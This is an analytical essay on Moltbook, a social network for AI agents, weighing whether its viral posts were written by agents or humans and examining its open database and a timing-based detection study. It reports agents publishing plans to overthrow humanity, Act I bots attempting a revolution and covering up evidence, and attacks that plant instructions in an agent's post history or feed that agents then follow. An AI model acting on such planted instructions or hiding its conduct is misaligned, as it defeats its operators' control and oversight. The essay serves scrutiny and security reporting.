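This may have been the account that Alexander saw, or someone else may have used the same trick. Either way, the explanation for the impersonation is the best documented of any case here, because someone who carried it out described the steps. Whoever controlled the false Grok account could have written the declaration of love themselves or had a language model write it.

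A later message very probably did come from Grok, but only because a person had asked the chatbot to write one to Moltbook. Alexander believed it was real because the request was so boring. The message told the agents that they were proof of "something emergent and kind of beautiful" and claimed that Grok had been "lurking hard" on their site.

An agent named Shellraiser declared itself king of Moltbook and received 316,416 upvotes. When Moltbook claimed 147,000 agents, its leading post had about 22,000 upvotes, according to one tally. Alexander reasoned that the site didn't have 316,416 agents, so the operator must have found a way to add unlimited votes. He also saw a motive in a Shellraiser memecoin, though he didn't trust its supposed market value of $4.35 million.

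His arithmetic was less decisive by Monday, when the site claimed more than 1.5 million agents. His conclusion is still very likely right. Field reported that one person could create any number of agents, so even votes from 316,416 separate accounts would not have come from that many independent agents. It is less clear who inflated the count. Alexander was sure that a human had orchestrated the campaign, but the operator and other holders of the coin would all have profited from the attention.

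Inflated votes are also no evidence of who wrote a post, but they matter because votes determined which posts visitors and reporters saw. The New York Post, for example, had treated the popularity of the "total purge" manifesto's author as news. Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with those votes, but after Shellraiser a high count was weak evidence that many agents agreed with a post.

### A plan to overthrow humanity

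On 1 February, the X user KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots showing how they had got their bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity". The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reproduces the accompanying claim that "everything on moltbook is fake" and "just humans posting through the backend".

The article describes KookCapitalLLC as directing the bot, which suggests an order to an agent, and in that case a model may have written the plan. But posting "through the backend" suggests that a person sent text straight to the server with the agent's key, and that person would have written all of it or pasted it from elsewhere. Either way, the idea of overthrowing humanity came from the operator, who openly said so. No outsider could establish as much about the "total purge" manifesto.

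Others found that posting as a bot was easy. A Wired reporter did so with help from ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026). Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* describes a publicly available program that let people post without an agent. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports that an open database let strangers post from other people's accounts.

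These demonstrations are weak support for KookCapitalLLC's "everything", because they show what a person could do, not how often people did it. A software engineer posting as 0xCygaar claimed more narrowly that humans pretending to be AI wrote most of the top posts. The Daily Dot pointed out that nobody could verify this. 0xCygaar also wrote that agents left to themselves post "random AI slop", which is close to what Alexander had found when he sent his own agent to the site. If so, agents were writing at least some of Moltbook, though probably not the parts that people were sharing.

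### Crustafarianism

The religion is the hardest case because the main witness, the agent's operator rk, says they were asleep when it happened. Alexander reports that rk also called the process "self organizing".

The faith was more structured than the early headlines suggested. Its founder, an agent named Memeothy, was the First Prophet, and the first 64 agents to join became prophets with the right to add verses to the scripture. The faith had five tenets and a divine lobster claw. One verse begins, "Each session I wake without memory," which accurately describes how OpenClaw agents work. Another agent, JesusCrust, reportedly attacked the church's website within a day.

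Much of this could plausibly have happened without a human author. Alexander notes that AI models left to talk freely often drift into mystical language about light and awakening, and did so before Moltbook existed. Other agents on Moltbook were also founding religions. One, TokhyAgent, spammed hundreds of posts with invitations to join a religion called Emergence. Given this tendency and the existing lobster jokes about OpenClaw, a religion about a lobster is roughly what one might expect from an agent left alone overnight.

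Alexander was more suspicious of how long Crustafarianism lasted. He cited an estimate that the Claude model behind many of the agents had about a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person four hours. He thought most of the new religions on Moltbook looked like about four hours' work. Crustafarianism and Emergence had gone further, and he suspected intervention, "maybe divine, more likely human".

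That is a reasonable suspicion, but not a strong argument. Running a small online church is mostly a series of short tasks, like greeting a new member or adding a verse, and an agent that rereads its notes at each heartbeat could do them one at a time. The website is a better reason to suspect rk's involvement. A web address usually costs money, so rk had probably either bought it or given the agent a way to pay. But an operator could give an agent a payment method for ordinary errands without having a church in mind.

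Even if rk was asleep the whole time, rk could have sent the agent a message earlier that evening telling it to start a religion. Li later looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of posts, and traced none of six viral phenomena to a clearly autonomous agent. The agent's files and rk's messages from that evening would be more direct evidence. Without them, the claim that the agent founded a religion unprompted is plausible but unproved.

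### "Fake"

People called all of these cases "fake". Stewart used the word for a post that did not exist and for posts connected with marketing, and Engadget repeated it while describing bots whose owners were promoting their own projects. Platformer used it for the credit card and for a joke about a CAPTCHA. KookCapitalLLC called everything on the site fake after publishing a single plan to overthrow humanity, and Fortune (2026) judged conversations about human extinction "largely fake". Alexander called the Grok account fake, found Crustafarianism "a bit more, uh, fake" than its rival, and assumed the value of Shellraiser's coin was fake too.

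Readers could therefore learn very little from the word about whether a model had written a post. A post that an operator requested is some evidence of what a model will write when asked, but an invented screenshot is no evidence about agents. Stewart was more precise by 6 February, when he told Huamani that Moltbook was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on topics that people had chosen. The table similarly sorts the cases by their best-supported explanation.

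| Case | Category | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal for an agent-only language | Invented image, probably | Whether this was the post Stewart could not find, and whether it had ever been on the site |
| "Why do we communicate in English at all?" | Promotional account, probably | Whether the operator asked for the post |
| Eudaemon_0's thread on private messaging, which Karpathy shared | Promotional account | Whether the agent or its operator wrote it, and on whose initiative |
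| Leaked credit card | Unresolved; the card number was invalid | Whether a person or a model invented the number |
| Agent that locked out its operator | Unresolved; one picture was years old | Whether any lockout took place |
| CAPTCHA with 10,000 clicks | Human text: a joke on X | Nothing important |
| "Grok" on its love for Musk | Human text or requested post, under a false name | Whether a person or a model wrote it |
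| The real Grok's message to Moltbook | Requested post | The full wording of the request |
| Shellraiser's 316,416 upvotes | Manipulated votes | Who inflated the count, and who wrote the post |
| KookCapitalLLC's plan to overthrow humanity | Requested post or human text | Whether a model wrote any of it |
| Crustafarianism | Unresolved | What rk had told the agent before going to sleep |

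## 31 January to 3 February: the security flaws and what they do and do not show

In most of the cases so far, if a human wrote the post, it was most likely the agent's own operator. Over the same weekend, security researchers found that a stranger could also have written it, because Moltbook's database was open to anyone who knew where to look and contained the keys to every account.

Operators could always post by hand, so a post under an agent's name might have been written by its operator. Press reports often confused this simpler weakness with the open database, which meant that someone other than the agent or its operator could have written the post.

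### Posting by hand

A person could post as an agent without hacking Moltbook, because the site accepted any text sent with a valid key. Reece Rogers of Wired tested this, according to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*. With ChatGPT's help, Rogers copied the commands that Moltbook supplies to agents and posted from a terminal. This one test proved that a person could pass as an agent, but it can't show how many other people were doing the same.

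A researcher at the security company Tenable posed as an AI agent for longer. *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how the researcher used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to build a small tool that could post, comment, follow and upvote. The researcher registered several accounts and worried that typing errors would give them away, but no one seemed to notice. The first post got no replies, and the second got three at once, all spam, including an invitation to "Join our Church" by installing a program. The researcher joined, so at least one member of a Moltbook church was human.

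The researcher also asked agents for interviews. The requests drew more spam at first, then some answers that seemed genuine, with details such as an operator's chicken-coop cameras. Attempts to get agents to run a command mostly failed.

Even the puzzle that Moltbook later added could not reliably keep humans from posting, because a person could have a language model solve it and then post their own text.

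### The open database

Moltbook kept its records on Supabase, a service that lets a website fetch data straight from a database. The code of such a site includes a public key, which identifies the site to the database and which any visitor can read. Exposing this key is normally harmless because separate access rules determine which records a visitor may see or change. Moltbook lacked those rules, so a stranger could use the public key to request the list of agents and get back the secret key that each agent posted with.

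Jamieson O'Reilly, who had tricked Grok into verifying his account, found the fault while waiting for Schlicht to reply about an earlier problem. Schlicht had told him, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", and asked him to send what he had, but then did not reply for a day. O'Reilly told 404 Media, which published his finding on 31 January, that two database commands would have protected the keys. Its reporters saw the list of keys and, with O'Reilly's permission, used the fault to change his Moltbook account.

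The cloud security company Wiz independently found the same fault within minutes of starting to look, as it describes in *Hacking Moltbook*. The fault let Wiz read 1.5 million agents' keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. The table of agents also contained claim codes, which a stranger could have used to take over an account before its owner finished setting it up.

Most of the exposed email addresses, 29,631 of them, came from people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers, not from people with agents on the site. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the fault exposed the addresses of more than 6,000 agent owners. The two groups together roughly make up Wiz's total.

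Moltbook's private messages are relevant to the fear that agents were looking for somewhere to plot. Agents could already talk privately there, although Tenable's researcher notes that a human had to approve each conversation first. Wiz found that some messages contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text. It reports no plots, but its researchers were looking for security problems, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

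The database also let strangers change what was already on the site. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post with "@galnagli - responsible disclosure test". Gal Nagli is the company's head of threat exposure. Someone who stole an agent's key could publish new posts as that agent, but rewriting an old post didn't require the agent's key.

The repairs took a little over three hours from Wiz's first message, because each one left something else open.

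| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook's maintainer on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that strangers can read the table of agents, including keys |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz discovers that strangers can still edit every post |
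| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the early-access email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

Anyone who had copied keys before 23:29 could have kept using them until Moltbook issued new ones. Sources disagree about whether it did. O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed the old keys still worked, since replacing them would lock agents out and Moltbook might have no way to send their owners new ones. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, published in March, reported that Schlicht had forced a reset of every key. Both could be right if the reset came after O'Reilly spoke. Either way, strangers may have been able to impersonate agents for longer than Wiz's timeline suggests.

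### Eighty-eight agents per owner

Wiz also found that Moltbook's database listed only about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million registered agents the site advertised, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The typical owner probably did not have dozens of agents, even though the average was that high. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that just over 16,000 accounts had completed verification on X. That is close to the number of owners in the database, 17,000, so most of them may have had a single verified agent. The other 1.48 million or so accounts had no confirmed owner. Some may have belonged to those 17,000 people, but the average counts all of them as theirs without evidence.

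According to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, Nagli wrote on X that his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of users, which was possible because Moltbook did not limit registrations. The Daily Wire put the number at about 500,000. If all of those were among the 1.5 million accounts, they made up about a third of the total, and without them the ratio would fall from 88 to about 59.

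Hardly any of the registered agents had posted. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected data from the site on 2 February, when its counter showed about 1.6 million agents. They found posts by only 20,894 of them, or 1.3%. Of those, 17,745 had a linked X account, which is also close to Wiz's count of owners. One person could have linked several agents, so the match does not prove that each owner had only one, but it does not support the idea that 17,000 people were each running 88 bots that posted often.

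Luo and colleagues probably missed some agents. They retrieved 86,497 posts, while Platformer reported more than 124,000 at about the same time. Even if each of the roughly 37,500 missing posts came from a different uncounted agent, fewer than 4% of registered agents would have posted.

These figures seriously weaken any argument that relied on the size of the crowd. Karpathy had been impressed by 150,000 connected agents, but a script could register an empty account in a fraction of a second. The figures also make apparent agreement among agents weaker evidence. Suppose 60 accounts reply to Pincer's post about its sleeping human, and all of them like the idea. They might have 60 different operators, or Dana's neighbor might have registered all of them that afternoon. Karma, the site's measure of reputation, is no more reliable. A sample record that Wiz published belonged to an agent called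 KingMolt, which had 502,223 points of karma but only 18 followers.

The ratio does not measure how many posts humans wrote, though. If 17,000 people each set up 88 agents, the ratio would be 88 to 1 whether they left the agents to post at their heartbeats or typed every post themselves and had the accounts send it. A ratio of one to one would be no better evidence that agents wrote the posts, because a person with a single agent can write all its posts.

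If anything, large fleets make typing by hand less likely, since nobody can keep up with 88 accounts for long. But the posts need not come from agents that choose what to write, because a short script can send the same advertisement from every account. Roytburg took Wiz's investigation to show that the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all", but the number of owners cannot establish this.

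### Could a stranger have forged the famous posts?

404 Media concluded that it was impossible to know how many of the posts had come from an AI, because anyone who knew about the flaw could have published whatever they wanted. That is correct if Moltbook's own records are the only evidence. While the database was open, an agent's name on a post did not prove that the agent or its operator had posted it. Neither 404 Media nor Wiz established when the exposure began. If the database had been open since the launch, the same doubt applies to the thread that Karpathy shared, the "total purge" manifesto and the founding of Crustafarianism.

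The Next Web went further than saying that a stranger could have forged a post. Its article on Meta's purchase of the site reported that "researchers confirmed" that a person had exploited the database to publish the most alarming post under an agent's credentials. The article does not name the researchers or explain how they confirmed this.

The article does not make clear which post it means. It first describes a call for a secret language and later a proposal for an encrypted channel, which came from different posts. The proposal for an agent-only language was probably the one Harlan Stewart could not find on Moltbook. If it never existed, faking it did not require a stolen key. The encryption thread was eudaemon_0's, and that agent's operator already had its key, so he could have written the thread by hand without using the database.

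The people who found the fault did not report any forgery of this kind. Wiz describes its own edit and says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of posts, votes and karma, but it identifies no misuse by anyone else. O'Reilly told 404 Media that "if someone malicious had found this before me", they could have posted as Karpathy's agent. Stewart's check led to people marketing apps, which is a reason to suspect the operators rather than intruders.

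No public evidence has emerged that anyone used the database fault to make a viral post. The false Grok account comes closest, because somebody admitted to using "an exploit", but the trick O'Reilly demonstrated for Grok did not require the database.

The lack of evidence does not rule out misuse, because someone who quietly used a stolen key might leave no trace that outsiders could see. O'Reilly and Wiz found the flaw separately within a short time, Wiz in minutes, so other people could well have found it too. But an operator whose agent suddenly called for human extinction would have had good reason to complain, and in several of the best-known cases the opposite happened. The operator of the agent that founded Crustafarianism took credit for it, and KookCapitalLLC boasted of the plan to overthrow humanity. Tenable's researcher saw no sign that anyone was compromising bots in bulk.

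It is therefore unlikely that a stranger forged the posts that operators publicly accepted as theirs. Forgery is harder to rule out for posts that no operator has claimed, but ordinary prompting or posting by hand would have been easier and produced the same result.

O'Reilly described a subtler attack to Gizmodo. Agents read their own earlier posts and tend to trust them. A stranger with a stolen key could plant instructions in an agent's history, and the agent might follow them at its next visit as if they were its own ideas. The resulting post would come from the right machine, a model would have composed it, and the operator could honestly say that nobody had asked for it. But it would not be emergent behavior, because a person had supplied the idea. There is no sign that anyone did this, but because it was possible, an operator's sincere denial doesn't rule out human instructions behind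 a post from those days.

Independent copies of the site can help show whether posts were edited. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collected new posts every two minutes. The published archive keeps only the most recent copy it collected of each post and does not log what changed, so it lacks the earlier versions that might reveal tampering. Screenshots are more useful, at least for the famous posts. Karpathy's source had captured the wording of eudaemon_0's thread by 30 January, so anyone can check whether the text changed after that. Neither the archive nor a screenshot can show who held the agent's key when a post went up.

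### How much of Moltbook did humans write?

O'Reilly had told Field that the human share was nearly impossible to measure, because Moltbook receives only a request. Nagli said, in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. Closing the database did not solve this, because operators could still post with their own keys. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of data collected up to the end of March, acknowledges that it cannot tell autonomous accounts from those that humans direct or operate.

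If an operator cooperated, a researcher could still trace individual posts using the records on the operator's computer. Estimating the share of human posts across the whole site would require either a representative sample of cooperating operators or a visible sign that distinguishes human posts from others.

Tenable's researcher guessed that long posts with a chatbot's typical formatting came from real bots. Those features might identify text that a model composed, but a person can ask ChatGPT for a long, neatly formatted manifesto and paste it in. Li later looked at the timing of posts instead, treating an outage of the site as a natural experiment. In the first days of February, nobody had an estimate of either kind, including the people announcing that most of Moltbook was fake.

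## February: when the debunking went further than its evidence

On 6 February MIT Technology Review published *Moltbook was peak AI theater*. Within two days, news outlets were treating it as the investigation that had settled the matter. The article stated flatly that the post Karpathy had shared was fake and "was written by a human pretending to be a bot", as quoted in Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026).

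The magazine later changed that sentence to describe the post as "reported to be fake" and as placed to advertise an app. The revised version includes a note about the source of the claim.

The first version stated who wrote the advertisement, which outsiders had no public way of knowing. The second repeats what others had reported and adds a motive. It leaves open whether eudaemon_0 or its operator wrote the advertisement, which the evidence did not settle.

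Platformer had called the post fake days before the magazine did. Its column was more careful about the privacy posts as a group, saying they "appear to have been promoting commercial services". 9to5Mac had also reported that two posts were fake, though Harlan Stewart had found only a link to marketing in them.

### From one post to most of the site

The magazine's sentence was about a single post. Business Today reported on 8 February that humans had written "the most dramatic posts on the platform". It also quoted Gaurav Sen, the chief executive of InterviewReady, who wrote on X that MIT Technology Review "has confirmed that posts on Moltbook were fake". Sen added that humans had generated the posts about "taking over humanity" and that the site's top downloads were malware.

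NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* presented those two additions as the magazine's own findings. NDTV probably took them from Sen, since its article introduces Karpathy in nearly the same words as Sen's post and cuts his remark at the same place, shortening "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" to "sci-fi takeoff". If so, NDTV told its readers that an investigation had found something Sen had claimed without giving evidence.

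A summary above NDTV's article made the even stronger claim that Moltbook "had mostly human posts". NDTV labels the summary as AI-generated, and it dates the site's launch to January 2024, two years too early.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moltbook’s Episode Turns Out To Be Theatrics* said that the post Karpathy had highlighted was later "shown" to be a human's work. Neither Business Today nor NDTV mentions any proof of this, such as an admission by the operator or a record from his computer. They quoted the magazine's sentence accurately, so they did not introduce the error in it, but they did introduce the incorrect plural.

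The same articles contained a reason to doubt their headlines. Both quoted Vijoy Pandey, a senior vice president at Outshift, part of Cisco, who said that people were watching "agents pattern-matching their way through trained social media behaviors". His view is skeptical of Moltbook but assumes that agents wrote the posts. MIT Technology Review also assumed this in places, since it discussed "even the bot-written posts" separately from those by people posing as bots. It mostly argued that the agents' activity meant little, which does not depend on who wrote the thread Karpathy shared.

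### Peter Girnus and the 20 minutes

According to Complex's *Moltbook, a Social Network Platform for AI, Reportedly Had Humans Influencing It* (2026), Peter Girnus said on X that he had written the manifesto in 20 minutes. Complex took the manifesto to be the post about private spaces that Karpathy had shared. It added the condition "if what Girnus claims is true" and mentioned no evidence beyond his word.

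The claim is hard to reconcile with other public information about the thread. Eudaemon_0 had named @calco_io as its operator. Girnus could have written the thread only if he was the person behind @calco_io, wrote the text for that person, or used a stolen key. Complex does not connect him with the account or with the messaging app. He may also have meant a different post, since "manifesto" fits "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" better than it fits a pitch for an app.

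The fact-checking site Lead Stories has documented that Girnus also writes first-person fiction. *Satirical Post About Owning 'Eleven Properties In The Metaverse'* (Schenk, 2026) examined a March story whose narrator loses a fortune in virtual real estate. In other posts, Girnus had presented himself as a director at the restaurant chain Tim Hortons and a vice president at OpenAI. His website lists him as a threat researcher in Austin, Texas.

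In April he posted as a producer of the White House Correspondents' Association dinner and described guests making off with 147 bottles of wine. When a board member of the association objected, he replied that the piece was "satirical fiction", that its speaker was "a first-person fictional narrator", and that he wrote in this format regularly (quoted in Payne, 2026, *FAKE 'Senior Coordinating Producer For The White House Correspondents' Association Dinner'*).

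Girnus regularly writes invented confessions, so an unsupported one from him is very weak evidence. This doesn't prove that he invented the Moltbook story, since both fact checks came later, dealt with other posts, and don't mention an admission about this one. The 20-minute detail doesn't support his claim either, because almost anyone could write a thread of that length in that time. KookCapitalLLC had at least published screenshots of how their bot came to announce its plan. Girnus's claim should therefore carry almost no weight in deciding who wrote the thread, and it doesn't change the other evidence about eudaemon_0.

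### Could people have typed all of it?

Some critics made claims about the whole site. The Hans India quoted an X user who wrote that the agents "are all fully prompted by their owners". It also quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who said "you can literally post anything you want there". Nagli was right about what people could do, but that doesn't show how often they did it. The Daily Dot was more cautious, answering "Kind of" to its own question of whether Moltbook was real.

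On 12 February the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 declared that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". It said in support that one person can register many agents, that people can post as agents, and that MIT Technology Review had found more human involvement than the site's promoters admitted. Those are good reasons to distrust the advertised number of users and to doubt any given post. They don't justify "everything" if "hype" is meant to imply that people wrote the posts, since a heavily overpraised site could still be full of text from language models.

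On 30 January, Scott Alexander rejected the idea that humans had dictated everything, saying there were "too many comments too quickly" for that. The homepage counter then showed about 22,000 comments after roughly two days. Five hundred people could have typed that many at 22 comments a day each, so the total alone was weak evidence at that point.

Moltbook's comment counter soon made the argument look far stronger. When the MIT Technology Review article appeared, the counter showed more than 8.5 million comments, or about 11 per second since the launch. If the roughly 17,000 owners in Wiz's count had typed them all, each would have had to write about 55 a day.

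But the counter may not be reliable. Li's preprint, dated 12 February, used 447,043 comments, about a twentieth of that total. Li's collection may well have missed a large share of the comments, but if it didn't, 17,000 people could have written them all with fewer than 30 each.

The number of comments, together with the heartbeat, makes it very unlikely that people typed most of Moltbook. Operators had installed software that visited the site on a schedule, with a checklist that included commenting. If humans had typed everything, those operators would have had to disable this function nearly everywhere and then write the comments themselves, at all hours. The claim that people typed all of Moltbook is false, because there are direct counterexamples, such as the comments by Alexander's own agent and the session that ChatBotKit logged.

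The number of posts doesn't show that agents chose what to write. A script could have produced the identically worded messages that Tech Brew had noticed, and an operator can also ask a model for a hundred posts on a set theme. Either would add to the total. Platformer reasonably took the number of posts as a sign that "much of Moltbook really is bot-generated". But later in the same column it described most of the posts as "purely machine-written", which the number of posts cannot show.

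The famous screenshots showed perhaps a few dozen of some 250,000 posts, so humans could have written every one of those few dozen without noticeably changing the totals.

In *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Alexander proposed another way of deciding what was real. He set aside whether the agents meant what they wrote and asked whether a post had real causes. His example was an agent complaining that its human makes it work on a tedious cryptocurrency site. An operator could check whether the agent had that job by looking at its recent tasks, but that would not show who wrote the complaint, since an operator could dictate a true anecdote and N8 Programs' agent had apparently composed a false one by itself.

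### What 17,000 owners can show

In an ArtReview opinion piece, Santiago Cortes drew a stronger conclusion from Wiz's count of owners. She quoted a Forbes report that about 17,000 people "were responsible for managing or spawning those agents", and wrote that the researchers' findings "confirm nothing happens on Moltbook that hasn't already been prompted".

But Wiz had only counted the owners listed in a database and had not examined what they told their agents. Some of those owners probably registered an agent that never posted, so the figure is not a count of writers either.

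Santiago Cortes also wrote that the viral screenshots about private languages, religions and secret communication "were easily traced back" to people with AI businesses to promote. Stewart had linked two screenshots, both about private communication, to such people. Nobody had traced Crustafarianism to such a business, and its origin remains unresolved.

### "Nothing happens without explicit human direction"

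More careful skeptics accepted that models wrote many of the posts but denied that this made the agents autonomous. MIT Technology Review called the arrangement "more puppetry than autonomy". It quoted Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which builds agent systems for businesses, who said that humans were involved at every step, "from setup to prompting to publishing", and that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the article on 3 March in *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) and reproduced this passage without qualification.

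Greyling was right that setup takes a person. He was partly right about prompting, since operators can edit their agents' files, but some may have left them close to the defaults.

He was wrong about publishing, because an agent can post at a heartbeat without anyone approving the text or knowing that it exists. The operator has given general permission, often just by sending a link. Similarly, an editor who asks a columnist for a piece every Friday has directed her to write, but hasn't given explicit direction for each sentence.

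Renstrom (2026), in *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn’t*, described people directing their bots to post on particular subjects, after which other bots join in. This is a plausible account of many threads, but the replies from other bots conflict with her title, because the person who requested the opening post did not request them and the replying agents' operators may have been asleep. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reported that more than 1,000 agents acted on material its researchers had placed on the site, so agents could respond to a stranger's text without a new request from their own operators.

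### The case for puppetry without the word "explicit"

Greyling's claim would have been much harder to refute without the word "explicit". Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report explaining that makers can give an agent a kind of personality and prompt it to behave calmly or aggressively. Those instructions still apply when the maker is away.

Dana gave Pincer no instruction on the night it wrote about its sleeping human, but people had written or influenced almost all of the text its model read. That text included Dana's SOUL.md, Moltbook's checklist, and a feed full of posts that other people had requested or shaped through their agents' personas.

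Operators could also steer an agent gradually. Complex noted that users were updating their agents' prompts and changing their goals. Suppose Dana reads Pincer's posts each morning and edits SOUL.md whenever they bore her. One day she adds "be bolder", and on another she deletes a line about being polite. After ten days, Pincer publishes a call for agents to rise up, at a heartbeat while she is asleep. The post would count as autonomous, and she could truthfully say that she never asked for it, even though her edits had been selecting for something like it.

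This is a serious objection to treating a scheduled post as emergent simply because no one requested it. It does not show that humans controlled every post, because the amount of human influence varied so much. A persona that orders an agent to resent its human supplies the theme of a rebellious post, whereas a list of prayer times does not supply a ruling on whether two agents are kin. If both count as human direction, then so does everything any program does, and the claim no longer distinguishes Moltbook from other software.

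Calling the agents puppets also ignores the model's training. Platformer recalled Act I, a 2024 project in which the pseudonymous researcher janus and others let bots talk with people and with one another. The bots once tried to stage a revolution, backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. People took part in those conversations, so Act I doesn't prove what bots do alone, but it makes it more plausible that models would produce such talk on Moltbook with very little encouragement.

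Pandey's and Greyling's explanations are therefore in tension, although the same article quoted both in support of the same conclusion. The more a post comes from patterns the model learned in training, the less its operator needed to contribute. Dana's agent could have posted about consciousness or rebellion even if Dana had written nothing about either.

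## February: an attempt to separate human from autonomous posts by their timing

Ning Li, of the School of Economics and Management at Tsinghua University, tried to measure the human influence on Moltbook from the times at which accounts posted. The first version of the resulting paper, *The Moltbook Illusion*, is dated 7 February, and a revised version with more data followed on 12 February. Both versions conclude that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

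Li's results don't support the conclusion, mainly because unprompted agents can easily post at irregular times and people at regular ones. The idea was still clever, and Li published the code so that others could check it.

### How the method works

An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, so Li reasoned that its posts should come at fairly even intervals. People prompt their agents whenever they feel like it, which should break up the rhythm. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an account's posts:

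CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Suppose Pincer posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 8 and 4 hours. The 8-hour gap occurs because its model generated no post at one wake-up. The average gap is 5 hours and the standard deviation is about 1.7 hours, so the CoV is 0.35. If all the gaps were equal, it would be 0. An account that posts in bursts with long silences between them can have a CoV above 2.

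Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The revised version covers 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts, from launch through 10 February. It also uses 447,043 comments, which Li puts at 11.6% of all comments from that time. Comments don't count toward the CoV, because an agent may answer a mention without waiting for its next heartbeat. Li required at least five posts per account, which left 9,838 accounts.

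| CoV | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Altogether, 15.3% of these accounts fell on the autonomous side and 54.8% on the human side. These are shares of accounts, not posts, and they leave out the 82% of accounts that posted fewer than five times, so they don't show how much of Moltbook people wrote.

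The score also describes an account's whole record, so it can't show where any single post came from. Suppose Pincer posts every four hours for 40 hours, and Dana also has it publish a manifesto half an hour after one of the scheduled posts. Pincer's CoV would be about 0.28, so all its posts, including the manifesto, would fall in the most regular category.

### Untouched agents with irregular timing

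Moltbook's checklist only required agents to consider posting, so an agent could wake up on time and not post. Outsiders see only the wake-ups that led to a post or a comment.

A simple calculation, which is not in Li's paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and each time posts with probability p, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then averages 1/p, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p. Dividing the second by the first gives:

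CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at one wake-up in five has p = 0.2 and a CoV of about 0.89. Li would class it as mixed, though nobody is prompting it. An agent would have to post at more than 75% of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. Real agents may not choose at random, and one that posted exactly once a day would be very regular.

Interruptions can push an agent's long-run CoV above 1.0, although random choices of this kind can't. Li reports that the site was down for about 44 hours in the middle of the study period. An agent with twenty 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap has a CoV of about 1.44, well inside the human-influenced range.

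It therefore matters whether Li removed the outage before calculating the scores. The methods section mentions removing only gaps of less than one second, to exclude duplicate submissions. If the outage stayed in, the method would fail even for an ideal agent. An agent that posted at every four-hour wake-up for the full fourteen days, except during the outage, would score about 1.02. The outage would not affect the scores of accounts that posted only before or only after it, and would hardly affect those of accounts that posted once a day.

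Schedule changes have a similar effect. Moltbook shortened its checking interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. Operators can also limit heartbeats to certain hours, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes, so that an agent goes quiet every night as a person would. The table gives scores for some invented accounts. Li did not do these calculations either.

| Invented account | CoV | Li's category |
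|---|---|---|
| Agent that posts at every four-hour wake-up, without interruption | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent that posts at one wake-up in five, at random | 0.89 | Mixed |
| Agent that posts every four hours for two days, then every half hour for five days | 1.12 | Human-influenced |
| Agent that posts every hour from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 1.40 | Human-influenced |
| Agent with twenty 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
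| Script that posts a person's advertisement every two hours | 0 | Autonomous |

Agents that wrote their own posts could also post at irregular times. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes agents that researchers had set to wake every 20 minutes. When the server ran short of resources or the agents hit Moltbook's limits, the researchers restarted sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. These restarts would have made the timing less regular, even though they were only meant to get the program running again and nobody had told the agents what to write.

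Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CoV for the 100 most active accounts that were still running in early March. All but one scored above 0.7, their threshold for calling an account irregular. They took this as evidence of automation, the opposite of Li's interpretation. The median gap for these accounts was under four minutes, and one account had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, so their results are not directly comparable with Li's, but they do show that a program working in bursts can be extremely irregular.

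In a reply to Li, Lewis accepts that regular timing is a meaningful sign of automation across many accounts, but argues that irregular timing doesn't prove human authorship. An agent may start running because someone mentioned it, retry after reaching a rate limit, or stop because its operator closed the laptop or ran out of paid usage.

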